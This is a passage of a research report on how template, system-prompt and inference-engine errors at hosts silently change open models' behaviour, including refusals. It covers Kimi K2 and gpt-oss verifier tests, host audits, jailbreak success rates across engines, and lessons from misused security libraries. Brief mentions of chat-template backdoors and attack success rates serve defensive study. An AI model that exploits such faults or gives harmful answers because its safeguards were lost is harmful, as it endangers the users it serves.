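vLLM had a good reason to discard unlisted arguments. Earlier versions let anyone who sent a request include their own chat template, and an attacker could write one with nested loops that used up the server's memory and processor time. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-61620* rates this flaw as moderate. According to Miggo's *CVE-2025-61620*, a security company's page on the same flaw, the first version with the patch was 0.11.0, the one the engineer tested. The patch and Kimi's function each made sense on their own, and a developer who tested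 either one alone could easily have missed the problem.

Moonshot corrected its published files to declare the argument explicitly. The engineer proposed a change to vLLM that passes the standard template arguments even when a tokenizer accepts them only through the catch-all. People who had already downloaded the model still had the old files, and the engineer begins the account by advising readers to use versions published after the corrections.

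### Stray text and discarded tool calls

Some conversations still failed after the generation prompt was restored. In earlier turns of these conversations, the model had called a tool without writing anything to the user, so the message text was an empty string. vLLM converts message text into a list of typed parts, so the empty string became a list with one empty part. Kimi's template was written to handle only strings, and it inserted the list into the prompt as literal text, `[{'type': 'text', 'text': ''}]`, as if the assistant had written it. Moonshot changed the template to handle both strings and lists.

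vLLM also threw away some calls that the model had written almost correctly. Kimi K2's format gives each tool call an identifier such as "functions.search:2", but the model sometimes wrote just "search:2". vLLM's parser found the function's name by splitting the identifier at the full stop. If there was no full stop, the parser hit an error and discarded the whole call.

The model tended to write short identifiers when the conversation history already contained them. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, the documentation for the test, says that Moonshot's own service had generated such identifiers and that earlier test cases could include them. They cause no trouble on that service, which renames all earlier identifiers before the model receives the conversation. The weights don't include this step, so a host that downloads the model has to add it. Correcting the rest of the prompt also made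 the short identifiers less common.

### What the fixes restored

About three quarters of the calls were valid after the fixes, though the engineer's account gives two sets of figures. Its table lists 1,007 valid and 318 invalid calls, while its text gives 971 and 316. The totals differ (1,325 and 1,287), so the figures probably come from separate runs. Moonshot's published results of 15 November 2025 match the table.

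Moonshot's test also measures whether a host makes tool calls on the same requests as Moonshot's service. Let *P* be the share of the host's calls that fall on requests where Moonshot's service also made one, and *R* the share of Moonshot's calls that the host matched. The score is

*F*<sub>1</sub> = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

After the fixes, *P* was 82.0% and *R* was 85.2%, for a score of 83.6%. A perfect score is unrealistic because the software picks tokens partly at random. In Moonshot's repeated tests of its own service, the score averaged 84% and once fell to 82.7%. By this measure, the repaired setup matched Moonshot's service about as closely as that service matched itself from one test to the next. Before the fixes, with 248 calls against 1,286, the score could not have exceeded 32%.

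Some of the remaining invalid calls were to tools that the current request didn't offer, such as an image generator from earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which limits the model to tokens that fit the available tools. vLLM had no equivalent. Moonshot's perfect validity score therefore reflected both the weights and the Enforcer, and a host with correct formatting could still score lower.

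Moonshot's own templates also contained errors, which a host would have reproduced by copying them exactly. According to Hugging Face's *Update tokenizer_config.json*, an earlier version of the Kimi K2 template left out all previous tool calls, and fixing it raised the model's score on an airline customer-service test from 14% to 50%. In January 2026 Moonshot replaced a wrong special token in a later model's template and removed the default system prompt, which it said might cause "unexpected behaviours", according to a copy of the model's documentation in Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.5*.

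### Moonshot's tests for hosts

Moonshot released the K2 Vendor Verifier after many users complained about tool calls on other companies' servers. It reports both the *F*<sub>1</sub> score and the share of valid calls, and a host can do well on only one of them. In the November 2025 results, all 1,042 tool calls from the host Groq were valid, but its *F*<sub>1</sub> score was 69.5%, below the 80% that Moonshot considers acceptable.

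Moonshot sells access to Kimi in competition with the hosts it ranks, and it uses its own service as the standard. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* also promotes that service by citing an outside evaluation. But Moonshot published the test script and half of the requests, so hosts and customers can check results themselves.

A broader test followed in 2026, together with the model Kimi K2.6. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that many of the odd benchmark scores users reported came from wrong sampling settings. Sampling settings include temperature, which controls how random each token choice is, and top-p, which restricts the choice to the most probable tokens. Moonshot's service now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 in thinking mode. It also checks that applications send the model's earlier thinking back correctly.

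The differences between Moonshot's service and other hosts were widespread, and these rules did not explain all of them. The new test, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, has six checks.

| Check | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Pre-verification | Whether the host enforces the required settings |
| OCRBench | Reading text in images, as a five-minute test of image handling |
| MMMU Pro | Processing of varied visual inputs |
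| AIME 2025 | Long answers to competition maths problems |
| K2VV ToolCall | When the model calls tools, and whether the calls are valid |
| SWE-Bench | Complete programming tasks |

A host must pass the pre-verification before running the benchmarks. The evaluation includes maths problems because long answers can expose faults that don't show up in short ones, such as errors in stored calculations or damage from compressing the weights. Moonshot has not released the programming check, which needs a separate sandbox. The whole evaluation took about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each, so a host is unlikely to run it after every small change.

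Moonshot also gives hosts access to models before release, works with the developers of vLLM and other engines to fix faults in the engines themselves, and plans a public leaderboard. Early access gives hosts more time to prepare. Baseten, one of the hosts, says that it is "all too common to introduce bugs" when a company rushes to support a model on its release day.

### gpt-oss and the harmony format

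OpenAI faced a similar problem when it released its open gpt-oss models in August 2025. It had trained them on a new format called harmony and warned that they would not work correctly without it (OpenAI, 2025). Harmony has five roles, and if instructions conflict, the model should follow the system message first, then the developer message, which contains the application's instructions, and then the user.

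The format also divides the model's output into channels. If a user asks "What is 2 + 2?", the model first writes a note on the "analysis" channel, for example that this is simple arithmetic. It then writes "2 + 2 = 4" on the user-facing "final" channel. The host should normally delete the analysis from the history before the next question. But if the model has called a tool, the host must keep the analysis and send it back with the tool's result. A host can therefore apply the right template to the first message and still handle later ones incorrectly.

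A host that mixes up the channels and displays the analysis channel could expose users to harmful text, even if the final answer is a refusal. OpenAI did not train the analysis channel to the same safety standards as the final answer and tells hosts not to show it to users. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025) adds that the channel might reveal the application's private instructions. Neither guide estimates how often hosts make this mistake or how much of the text is harmful.

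Even a careful host could have misconfigured gpt-oss by following OpenAI's first instructions. Users on Hugging Face found that the harmony guide was inconsistent with the published template and OpenAI's software library. Dominik Kundel of OpenAI confirmed that the library was right and the guide was wrong about which token should end an earlier answer in the conversation history. Another user found that a settings file did not list the token that ends a tool call among the stop tokens, so the model kept writing after its call. The user wrote that it "kind of goes off the rails".

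### Checking gpt-oss, and what the first comparison found

Six days after the harmony guide, OpenAI published instructions for testing a host's setup. Kundel (2025), in *Verifying gpt-oss implementations*, recommends starting with a quick set of tool-call requests. The setup should produce no invalid requests and score above 90% on two measures, pass@*k* and pass^*k*. The first counts a task as passed if at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and the second only if all of them do. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, then

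pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup> and pass^*k* = *p*<sup>*k*</sup>.

With *p* = 0.9 and five attempts, pass@*k* is above 99.9% but pass^*k* is only 59%, so pass^*k* is much better for detecting intermittent faults.

Kundel calls this a smoke test, which can reveal major faults but can't guarantee accuracy. For more certainty, a host can run AIME (competition maths problems), GPQA (science questions) and HealthBench (health conversations), then compare its scores with OpenAI's.

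A 2025 comparison showed why hosted models need checking. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ran the AIME problems 32 times on each of several hosts of gpt-oss-120b, the larger gpt-oss model. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports that six hosts each had a median score of 93.3%, while Groq scored 86.7%, Amazon 83.3% and Microsoft's Azure 80.0%. CompactifAI scored 36.7%, but it sells compressed models, so altered weights may well explain its result.

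Azure scored low because an old version of vLLM had ignored the setting for reasoning effort, a Microsoft employee confirmed. Every request ran at medium effort, even when the customer had asked for high. In harmony, this setting is a line of text in the system message, so customers' requests probably reached the model with the wrong line or without one. Microsoft fixed the fault, and by 20 August both Azure and Groq scored 93.3%. Amazon scored 80.0%, and Willison had found no explanation for its earlier low score.

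The Azure case is stronger evidence than the Kimi test that such faults occur in real use, because a major host was serving customers while the error was present. The Kimi test also shows that an official model and a released version of a widely used engine could fail when used together and give no warning.

### What the tests leave out

Neither case includes a measurement of safety. The engineer who debugged Kimi K2 reported no refusal rates from before or after the fixes, and Artificial Analysis compared the gpt-oss hosts that August on maths and science questions. The Kimi K2 fault may have affected safety, because the missing generation prompt is part of the template region, and Leong and colleagues found that other models rely on that region when they refuse. But Kimi K2 was not among those models, and a server that often failed to produce a proper reply might also have produced fewer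 usable harmful answers.

The published tests for hosts wouldn't settle the matter, because none lists a refusal test. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, has a test for hosts of its own models that covers some unusual faults, such as sorting a tool's parameters alphabetically, which can make the model worse at using the tool. Artificial Analysis now compares hosts with its own installation of each model. In August 2026 it reported that some gpt-oss-120b hosts scored 22% on tool calls, against 37% for its own installation (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The current version of this comparison, described in *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology*, still measures only abilities.

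| Test for hosts | What it covers |
|---|---|
| K2 Vendor Verifier | Tool calls |
| Kimi Vendor Verifier | Settings, images, maths, tool calls, programming |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss checks | Tool calls, response structure, maths, science, health |
| MiniMax's verifier | Tool calls, completed answers, answering in the right language, order of parameters |
| Endpoint Accuracy Index | Tool calls, hard academic questions, recall from long texts |

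OpenAI's health conversations come closest to a safety test, since bad medical advice can hurt someone. But a model can give good medical advice and still help with a request it should refuse. As of early December 2026, no developer seems to have added checks for refusals to its tests for hosts. On 1 December, Artificial Analysis announced a Safety Index, which scores models on refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, but its index of hosts doesn't include those requests.

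A separate refusal test is needed because a formatting fault can affect refusals while barely lowering other scores. In Shen and colleagues' tests, Llama 2 7B gave far more harmful answers without its template but lost very little accuracy. A missing generation prompt may be an exception, since a fault of that kind serious enough to affect refusals may also lower the other scores.

A host could also pass these tests despite a fault in harmony's developer message, which contains both the application's instructions and its list of tools. If the host lost the whole message, it would probably fail the tool-call test. But if it lost only the instructions, as in the pharmacy example, the model could still call the tools and solve the maths problems.

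Hosts also have a commercial reason to focus on what the tests measure. *Not pinning your OpenRouter provider*, a July 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, warns researchers about differences between hosts. In a comment, its author suspected that hosts adjust their systems for speed, cost and ability, possibly without preserving other behaviour such as safety.

Refusals can differ between two services that offer a model under the same name. *The name is not the model*, a June 2026 test of a closed Gemini model, found that one service gave harmful answers to 57% of 100 requests and the other to 12%. The cause could have been a hidden prompt, a filter or different weights, so the difference can't be attributed to a formatting fault.

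## How often deployers make these errors

The Kimi K2 and Azure cases show that integration errors occur on real servers, but two cases are too few to estimate how common they are. Nobody seems to have published the share of live deployments with a template or system-prompt error that affects safety. Researchers have counted related things, such as hosts whose output differs from a reference copy, bugs that users reported, and applications that send no system prompt.

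### Two old templates among five hosts

The closest thing to a direct count is a small check by Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, a paper on verifying that a host runs a model as advertised. In November 2025 they sent 2,000 prompts to five public hosts of Llama 3.1 8B, with the temperature at zero so that the software should always pick the most probable token. They then ran each host's answers through their own copy of the model. If *t*\* is the host's token at some position, *t̂* the token their copy preferred, and ℓ the score their copy gave each token, the divergence at that position is

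min(ℓ[*t̂*] − ℓ[*t*\*], Δ<sub>max</sub>).

This is zero when both chose the same token, and the cap Δ<sub>max</sub> stops a few very odd tokens from dominating the average. For comparison, the researchers also scored copies of the model that they had compressed by known amounts.

Groq and Silicon Flow had scores consistent with the numerical precision they advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. The researchers checked Cerebras and DeepInfra by hand and found that both used an earlier Llama template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of their divergence.

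Two of the five hosts therefore used an outdated format, but the five were a case study, so this doesn't establish an error rate of 40%. Even a random sample of that size would give a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 85%. The older template may also have been a deliberate choice, and the check didn't measure whether it changes refusals. Karvonen and colleagues treat a high score as evidence of a different specification and make no claim about quality.

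### Hosts whose output differs from the original

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) reports a larger audit, run in the summer of 2024. It covered 31 endpoints run by nine companies, with each endpoint serving one of four Llama models. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's released weights.

The test collects several answers to each prompt from the host and from a reference copy, then asks whether answers resemble each other less across the two sets than within them. Let *k*(*y*, *y*′) be the number of positions at which two answers have the same token, *P* the reference's distribution of answers and *Q* the host's. For each prompt, the distance is

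E<sub>*P*,*P*</sub>[*k*] + E<sub>*Q*,*Q*</sub>[*k*] − 2E<sub>*P*,*Q*</sub>[*k*],

where the subscripts show where the two answers come from. It is zero if the distributions are the same. In simulations with about ten answers per prompt, the test caught known changes to a model, such as compression, in a median of 77.4% of trials. It could therefore have missed some altered endpoints. It could also have flagged one or two faithful ones by chance, if the audit used the same 5% false-alarm rate as the simulations.

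The result doesn't show why the 11 endpoints differed. Gao and colleagues mention compressed weights, hidden watermarks and wrongly implemented sampling settings as possible causes, and a wrong template could produce the same result. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) notes that hosts may also rewrite prompts or add safety layers. An endpoint with an added safety layer would count as different even though it might refuse more than the original.

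Some differences in output don't matter in practice. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) changed only the attention backend, the code that carries out one part of the model's calculation, within a single engine. The generated text changed on 39% to 55% of prompts. Small rounding differences can change which of two nearly equal tokens the model picks, and all the text after that token may then differ. A study that counted every changed answer as a fault would find faults in almost every deployment.

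Later audits have mostly improved the method. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) needs only one call per prompt and uses ordinary-looking questions, so a dishonest host would struggle to recognise the test and behave better during it. In *Ventor-QTest*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) repeat short requests many times and also look for rare large deviations in long answers. They found that these deviations varied across seven snapshots of hosted services. Like the earlier tests, both measure distance from a reference and would need to be combined with harmful requests to assess refusal.

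Hosts' own disclosures don't show how often deployers make these errors. *Silent Updates* (2026) scored seven hosts on transparency, and six met three of the four criteria. The main gaps in disclosure concerned compression and changes to the models hosts had taken from developers.

### The same model on five engines

Inference engines are another source of variation. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) found 200 of them in January 2026: 121 programs to run on one's own machines, 51 managed services and 28 routers that pass requests on to other services. Forty-four had gone six months without a change to their main code, so they are unlikely to handle newer models' templates well.

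Researchers often leave out which engine they used. Pape and colleagues collected more than 35,000 papers from five leading conferences between 2023 and 2025, and used a language model to pick out 9,018 whose authors had run open models themselves. Three quarters of these linked to code or a project page. Of the 2,257 that did not, only 820 (36%) named the engine. Of the 5,638 linked GitHub repositories that contained any code, 1,778 didn't list the software it depended on. These gaps in record-keeping aren't deployment errors, but they make it hard to check whether a published safety result depended on a fault in the engine.

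Pape and colleagues also tested five engines (vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama) with the same weights, hardware and sampling settings. They measured safety with JailbreakBench, a set of prompts for testing whether a model's refusals can be bypassed. The attack success rate for DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, a small reasoning model trained on a larger model's output, varied by 8.9 percentage points across engines. This model was already weak, with attacks succeeding 51.8% of the time on vLLM. The other model in the safety test, Llama 3.1 8B, was robust on every engine, with an attack success rate of 2% on vLLM.

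A missing template, or one from another model, can't explain the 8.9 points, because the researchers applied each model's own template before passing the text to the engine. However, Ollama still added a start token to the prompt even when set to pass it through unchanged, and LMDeploy did the same for the distilled model. If the template has already added a start token, this produces the duplicate described earlier. The engines' default settings also caused problems, which showed up in GSM8K scores.

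| Model and engine | Correction | Gain in maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B on Ollama | Extra start token removed | 8.3 points |
| R1 Distill 7B on Ollama | Extra start token removed | 7.4 points |
| R1 Distill 7B on LMDeploy | Extra start token removed | 4.7 points |
| R1 Distill 7B on Ollama | Default penalty on repeated tokens turned off | 11.7 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B on Ollama | Default penalty on repeated tokens turned off | 1.7 points |

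The remaining causes were numerical. For example, engines save time by reusing earlier calculations or by rounding in a different order. These causes usually had smaller effects on accuracy, raising it in some cases and lowering it in others.

Pape and colleagues traced all of these causes on maths and science questions, not on the jailbreak prompts, so it's unclear whether the extra start token or the repetition penalty contributed to the 8.9 points. The experiment shows that the engine can affect safety even when the deployer has the right template, but it doesn't show how many deployers use an engine that makes their model less safe.

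### Thousands of templates on Hugging Face

*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Hugging Face held more than 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories, with 3,130 distinct chat templates among them. This variety isn't evidence of error, because model families need different formats and developers publish corrections, as Moonshot did for Kimi K2. Two templates may also differ in their code and still produce the same tokens.

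The count may also include files that carry the wrong model's template. To find these errors, someone would have to match every file to its original model, run both templates on the same sample conversations and compare the tokens. Each template appears in 58 repositories on average, which suggests how far a mistake might spread, although the distribution is surely very uneven.

In a much larger test, reported in *Bolo*, Li, Petrovic and Park (2026) tried to run 5,444 popular Hugging Face models of up to 16 gigabytes using the site's official sample code. Averaged across tasks, 69.3% ran. Installing missing software packages raised this to 88%, which means many of the failures had stopped the program with an error message. The test also covered models for other tasks, such as classifying images. It measured only whether a model ran, so a chat model that had lost its template but still produced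 text would have counted as a success.

### Why bug reports favour loud failures

Two research groups have reviewed bug reports by hand. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers five engines, including vLLM and llama.cpp. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers problems that users of three model families reported to the developers.

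| | Liu and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Where the reports came from | Five inference engines, up to December 2024 | DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen, up to April 2025 |
| Cases | 929 | 705 |
| Crashes | 65% | 61.1% |
| Wrong output | 13% | 33.9% (incorrect functionality) |
| Mistakes by the user | Left out | 25.4% (faulty configuration) |

Liu and colleagues classed only 12 cases, about 1%, as silent errors, and traced 12 cases to incorrect tokenization. They use "silent errors" to mean hidden internal faults, a narrower group than the silent failures that matter for refusal. Some of those failures would count as wrong output instead. Neither figure is a good guide to how often such faults occur, because people can only report faults they notice.

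The number of reports of a fault depends on both how often it occurs and how often people report it. Liu and colleagues had 603 crashes and 12 silent errors in their collection, so if people were 50 times as likely to report a crash, the two would be about equally common. Nobody knows the real ratio, but a crash stops someone's work, while a chatbot that answers a harmful request in good English gives its operator no reason to complain.

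Developers can miss such faults in their own services. Karvonen and colleagues cite a bug at Anthropic that went undetected for weeks, even though it kept the most likely tokens from being picked and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts. A lost refusal may be harder to notice.

The way the two groups selected reports adds to the bias. Liu and colleagues excluded unresolved reports and cases of user error, so a deployer who had chosen the wrong template would not appear. Yu and colleagues included configuration mistakes, but first searched for words such as "crash", "error" and "unexpected", which cut 5,302 reports to 2,176 before anyone read them. The categories for bad output are also built around text that looks wrong. Liu and colleagues sorted 102 cases of strange text into garbled characters, incoherence, inconsistency between runs or setups, abnormal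 length and repetition. A fluent harmful answer would fit only under inconsistency, and only if someone had compared it with a refusal from a correct setup.

### Defects in finished applications

Researchers can find errors by reading an application's code, without waiting for anyone to complain. *Are LLMs Correctly Integrated into Software Systems?* (Shao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) examined 100 open-source applications that look up passages in a database and give them to a language model. The study found 546 defects of 18 kinds, and 77% of the applications had more than three kinds.

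The most relevant error is a prompt that doesn't tell the model what to avoid, which affected 14 of the 100 applications. RealChar, an application that plays fictional characters, answered a question about how to hack into someone's social media account when it used GPT-3 without such restrictions. In the study, 83% of the applications didn't check the format of the model's input, but this refers to the documents that people upload, such as scanned pages that the model can't read, not to chat templates. OpenAI's servers normally build the template for its GPT models, which 82% of the applications used, so the sample would contain few template errors even if the programmers were careless.

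Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Code Smells*, used an automated tool to search 692 open-source projects. In 175 of them (25.3%), at least one chat request had no system message. In a hand-labelled sample of files, all 16 of the tool's warnings about missing system messages were correct, and it missed one case.

But the tool reads one file at a time, so it can report a system message as missing when the project adds it in another file, as Chenail-Larcher and colleagues acknowledge. Many requests, such as sorting invoices by date, don't need a system message. The tool can also miss projects that do have a problem, because a project can send a system message that contains no safety instruction, or send a good one that the template then discards. The true share of projects that lack a safety prompt they need could be higher or lower than 25.3%.

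In the same search, 55.1% of projects called a model by a general name, which the provider can redirect to a newer version. Safety tests of these applications may go out of date even if their code doesn't change.

### What a sound study would sample and measure

A study of how common these errors are would have to record separately, for each deployment, whether the tokens that reach the model differ from the developer's format and whether the model refuses less as a result. Cerebras and DeepInfra would count as differing in format because of their older Llama template, but only a refusal test could show whether this made their models refuse less. The study should count a safety prompt as missing only if the developer's safety results, or the deployer's own, depended on it.

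No single list covers all deployments, so the sample would have to come from at least three.

| Population | What to draw at random | How to inspect it |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts | Pairs of a host and an open model | Send test requests through the public interface |
| Converted models | Repositories of chat models | Load the file in common engines with default settings and read the tokens |
| Private deployments | Organisations that run a model themselves | Ask the operator to log the final tokens and run the test requests |

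The results should also be weighted by use, because a fault at one large host can affect more people than the same fault in a thousand rarely downloaded files. Private deployments are the hardest group to study. Operators who agree to take part are probably more careful than those who refuse, so the estimated error rate for private deployments would tend to be too low.

The researchers would send the same harmful and harmless requests to each deployment and to a reference copy with the same weights and compression. They should also run copies with deliberate faults, such as no template, an old template or no system prompt, which would help match a host's behaviour to a likely cause. Karvonen and colleagues did this with compressed models. The harmless requests would show whether the deployment had lost its refusals or was producing nonsense.

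The sample would need to be far larger than five hosts. To estimate a share *p* to within a margin *e* with 95% confidence, a simple random sample needs about

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *e*²

deployments, which is 385 for a margin of five percentage points in the worst case, when *p* is one half. Each deployment would need a fair number of requests too. Detecting a rise in the harmful-response rate from 5% to 15% four times out of five takes roughly 140 harmful requests to the deployment and 140 to the reference.

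With so many deployments, false alarms become a problem. If the test wrongly flags 5% of sound deployments, a sample of 400 with no faults at all would still produce about 20 flags. Researchers can correct for this if they know the false-alarm rate α and the share *s* of real faults that the test detects. When the test flags a share *f* of deployments, the estimated true share is

(*f* − α) / (*s* − α).

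With α at 5% and *s* at 80%, a flagged share of 10% would mean that about 6.7% of deployments had a fault.

A survey on a single day would mostly catch long-lasting faults. xAI's faulty update to Grok was live for only 16 hours, and Microsoft repaired Azure's gpt-oss service within weeks of the model's release. Repeating the survey on random dates, with extra checks just after a new model comes out, would show how often faults appear and how long users are exposed to them.

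## What misused security libraries teach

Software can also keep working with its protection off when programmers misuse a security library (ready-made code for tasks such as encryption). Researchers have studied these mistakes for well over a decade, so there is much better evidence on how common they are and what prevents them than there is for misconfigured language models. The closest precedent is certificate checking.

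When a program opens an encrypted connection, the server sends a certificate, a signed file that states the server's name. The program must check that a trusted authority signed the file and that the name matches the intended server. Otherwise, anyone who controls the network can pose as that server and read everything the program sends.

If a programmer turns the check off by mistake, the program still connects, encrypts its data and gets correct answers from the real server, so nothing looks different until someone attacks the connection.

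### The setting for which "true" was the wrong value

*The Most Dangerous Code in the World* (Georgiev, Iyengar and colleagues, 2012) tested whether software other than web browsers checks certificates correctly. The software included payment code for online shops, cloud storage programs and a bank's mobile app. The researchers diverted each program's connections to their own server, which presented three bad certificates. They had made two themselves, one with the right name and one with a wrong name. The third was genuine, but an authority had issued it for a different domain. A correct program refuses all three. Code from Amazon and PayPal failed the test, as did Chase's Android banking app.

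Most of the underlying libraries worked correctly, and the mistakes were in the code that called them. The best example involves cURL, a widely used library for fetching data from servers. One of its settings turns the signature check on or off. Another controls the name check, and in 2012 it took a number from 0 to 2. At 2, the default, the name in the certificate had to match the server's, while at 1 the certificate only had to contain some name.

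Amazon's code for shops written in PHP set both options to "true". This was right for the signature, but for the name check "true" became the number 1. In trying to turn the check on, the programmer had replaced a safe default with an unsafe value. An attacker could then use a genuine certificate for their own domain. Because the signature was valid and the certificate contained a name, the shop's server would connect and send its customers' payment details to the attacker.

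PayPal made the same mistake while correcting another. An early version of its PHP code turned both checks off. The version released on 27 April 2012 set both to "true", which turned on the signature check but only set the name check to 1.

Daniel Stenberg, cURL's lead developer, objected to the paper's description of this interface as "almost perversely bad". In *libcurl claimed to be dangerous* (2012), he pointed out that the setting had worked this way for over ten years without a complaint, and that the researchers had not reported the problem to the project. But he changed the setting within a month. The curl documentation gives the history of the value 1.

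| cURL version | What happens if a program sets the name check to 1 |
|---|---|
| Up to 7.28.0 | The connection succeeds even if the name is wrong |
| 7.28.1 (November 2012) to 7.65.3 | cURL returns an error and leaves the setting as it was |
| 7.66.0 (2019) onwards | cURL checks the name, as with 2 |

The 2012 change protected even programs that ignored the error, because the setting normally stayed at its default of 2. It worked without Amazon or PayPal correcting their code, although each shop needed a new version of cURL. In March 2019, more than six years after cURL had stopped accepting 1, a user reported that PHP's manual still gave the old meaning of that value (hanno, 2019).

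Georgiev and colleagues found similar traps in other libraries. Java's built-in library raised an error if a text field held an unknown value, but silently skipped the name check if the field was empty. GnuTLS returned a negative number for some failures but zero for others, including an untrusted signature. The text browser Lynx checked only for negative numbers, so it accepted certificates that anyone could have made.

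Corrections also spread slowly through layers of software. Apache HttpClient, a popular Java library, only began checking names in version 4. Several years later, other packages still included version 3, and programmers who used those packages often couldn't see which version they had. People who downloaded Kimi K2 before Moonshot corrected its template were in a similar position.

### How common the mistakes were in Android apps

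Georgiev and colleagues chose which programs to test, so their results don't give an error rate. Two studies of Android apps from the same period do. In *Why Eve and Mallory Love Android*, Fahl, Harbach and colleagues (2012) scanned 13,500 popular free apps and found that 1,074 (8.0%) contained code that might accept a false certificate. They then examined 100 selected apps by hand and successfully attacked 41. Many of the warnings were therefore real, but 41% isn't an estimate for all apps because the 100 were not a random sample.

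In *An Empirical Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Android Applications*, Egele, Brumley and colleagues (2013) looked at encryption more broadly. They downloaded 145,095 apps from Google's store and wrote a program, CryptoLint, to check those that used Android's encryption functions against six rules. CryptoLint finished analysing 11,748 apps, of which 10,327 (88%) broke at least one rule.

| Mistake | Apps | Share |
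|---|---|---|
| Weak encryption mode (ECB), chosen by default | 5,656 | 48% |
| Secret key written into the app, where anyone can extract it | 3,644 | 31% |
| Weak encryption mode (ECB), chosen explicitly | 2,000 | 17% |
| Fixed starting value where a random one is needed | 1,932 | 16% |
| Too little computation to slow down password guessing | 1,636 | 14% |
| Random-number generator started from a fixed value | 1,629 | 14% |
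| Same extra data mixed into every password | 1,574 | 13% |

The most common mistake came from a default. The encryption method AES works on blocks of fixed size, and a "mode" determines how it handles a message of several blocks. In ECB mode, it encrypts each block *M*<sub>*i*</sub> separately with the key *K*, giving

*C*<sub>*i*</sub> = *E*<sub>*K*</sub>(*M*<sub>*i*</sub>).

ECB turns identical blocks of text into identical encrypted blocks, so an eavesdropper can see where a message repeats itself. Programmers who asked for "AES" without naming a mode got ECB, and the documentation didn't mention this default. It accounted for nearly three quarters of the apps that used ECB. The encrypted text looked like nonsense and decrypted correctly, so nothing suggested a fault.

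Developers who meant well and tried repeatedly still sometimes misused the libraries. One password manager used ECB mode in its first versions. Over two years, its author switched to a better mode but gave it a fixed starting value, then made that value random but used a generator unsuitable for encryption.

The 88% somewhat overstates the danger, because not every broken rule creates a weakness that an attacker can use. Earlier studies had found misuse in 87% to 96% of applications but had not checked how valid or severe their findings were. To do so, Wickert, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2022) examined 936 open-source Java applications in *To Fix or Not to Fix*. They found misuse in a similar share of applications and classed nearly half of the misuses as highly severe. But about a quarter of the warnings about one common function were harmless, because the programs used it for something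 unrelated to security.

### An experiment with 256 Python developers

Scans of finished apps can't show whether a security mistake came from a bad library or a careless programmer, so Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) assigned developers to libraries at random in *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs*. They emailed about 52,000 people who had contributed to Python projects on GitHub, and 256 completed the study. Each participant used one of five encryption libraries for a short set of tasks, such as creating a key, storing it safely and encrypting a text. The instructions made clear that security mattered by describing an app for people who collect evidence of pollution or child labour in dangerous places.

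Two reviewers checked whether each solution worked and, if it did, whether it was secure. The table compares the libraries with PyCrypto, the most popular one, on tasks that use the same key to encrypt and decrypt. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

| Library | Designed to be easy to use | Odds of working code | Odds of secure code, if it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyCrypto | No | 1 | 1 |
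| M2Crypto | No | 0.26* | 2.20 |
| cryptography.io | Yes | 1.68 | 19.34* |
| PyNaCl | Yes | 1.58 | 11.29* |
| Keyczar | Yes | 0.10* | 24.54* |

The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), so these ratios look larger than the change in probability. If 20% of PyCrypto solutions were secure, for example, the odds would be 0.25. Multiplying by 19.34 gives odds of 4.8, which is a probability of 83%.

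The three simpler libraries made secure code much more likely, mainly because they left programmers fewer chances to choose badly. Simplicity also seems to have mattered within cryptography.io, which has a simple layer and a detailed one. The simple layer covered the tasks in the table, but participants needed the detailed layer for most tasks with separate public and private keys. On those tasks, the library's advantage over PyCrypto shrank to an odds ratio of about 1.5.

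But Keyczar's simple interface didn't help people who couldn't get the library to work. Its documentation was poor and didn't explain how to create a key from within a program. Only 23 Keyczar solutions worked, and 18 of those were secure. The programmers who succeeded may have been unusually able or patient, so that rate probably overstates how secure most programmers' code would be with Keyczar. Acar and colleagues note that, in practice, people who give up on Keyczar might turn to PyCrypto.

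Missing features caused other mistakes. PyNaCl had no function for turning a password into a key, so many of its users wrote insecure ones themselves. Checking a certificate was the hardest task. Only 22.4% of the participants who had to do it produced code that worked, and none of that code was secure.

Examples from the web also had a large effect. Eleven PyCrypto users chose DES, an obsolete encryption method, and nine of them mentioned posts that turned out to contain insecure code. No M2Crypto user chose an insecure method, although that library also left the choice to the user and its documentation had no examples. The top search results for M2Crypto happened to use AES.

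For 78 of 396 working solutions (19.7%), the programmer wrongly believed the code was secure. No library reduced this share by a statistically significant amount. Experience with Python made no clear difference to security, so hiring more experienced programmers might not solve the problem. The participants were unpaid volunteers who had probably thought harder about security than they would on an ordinary working day.

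### Which remedies reduced mistakes

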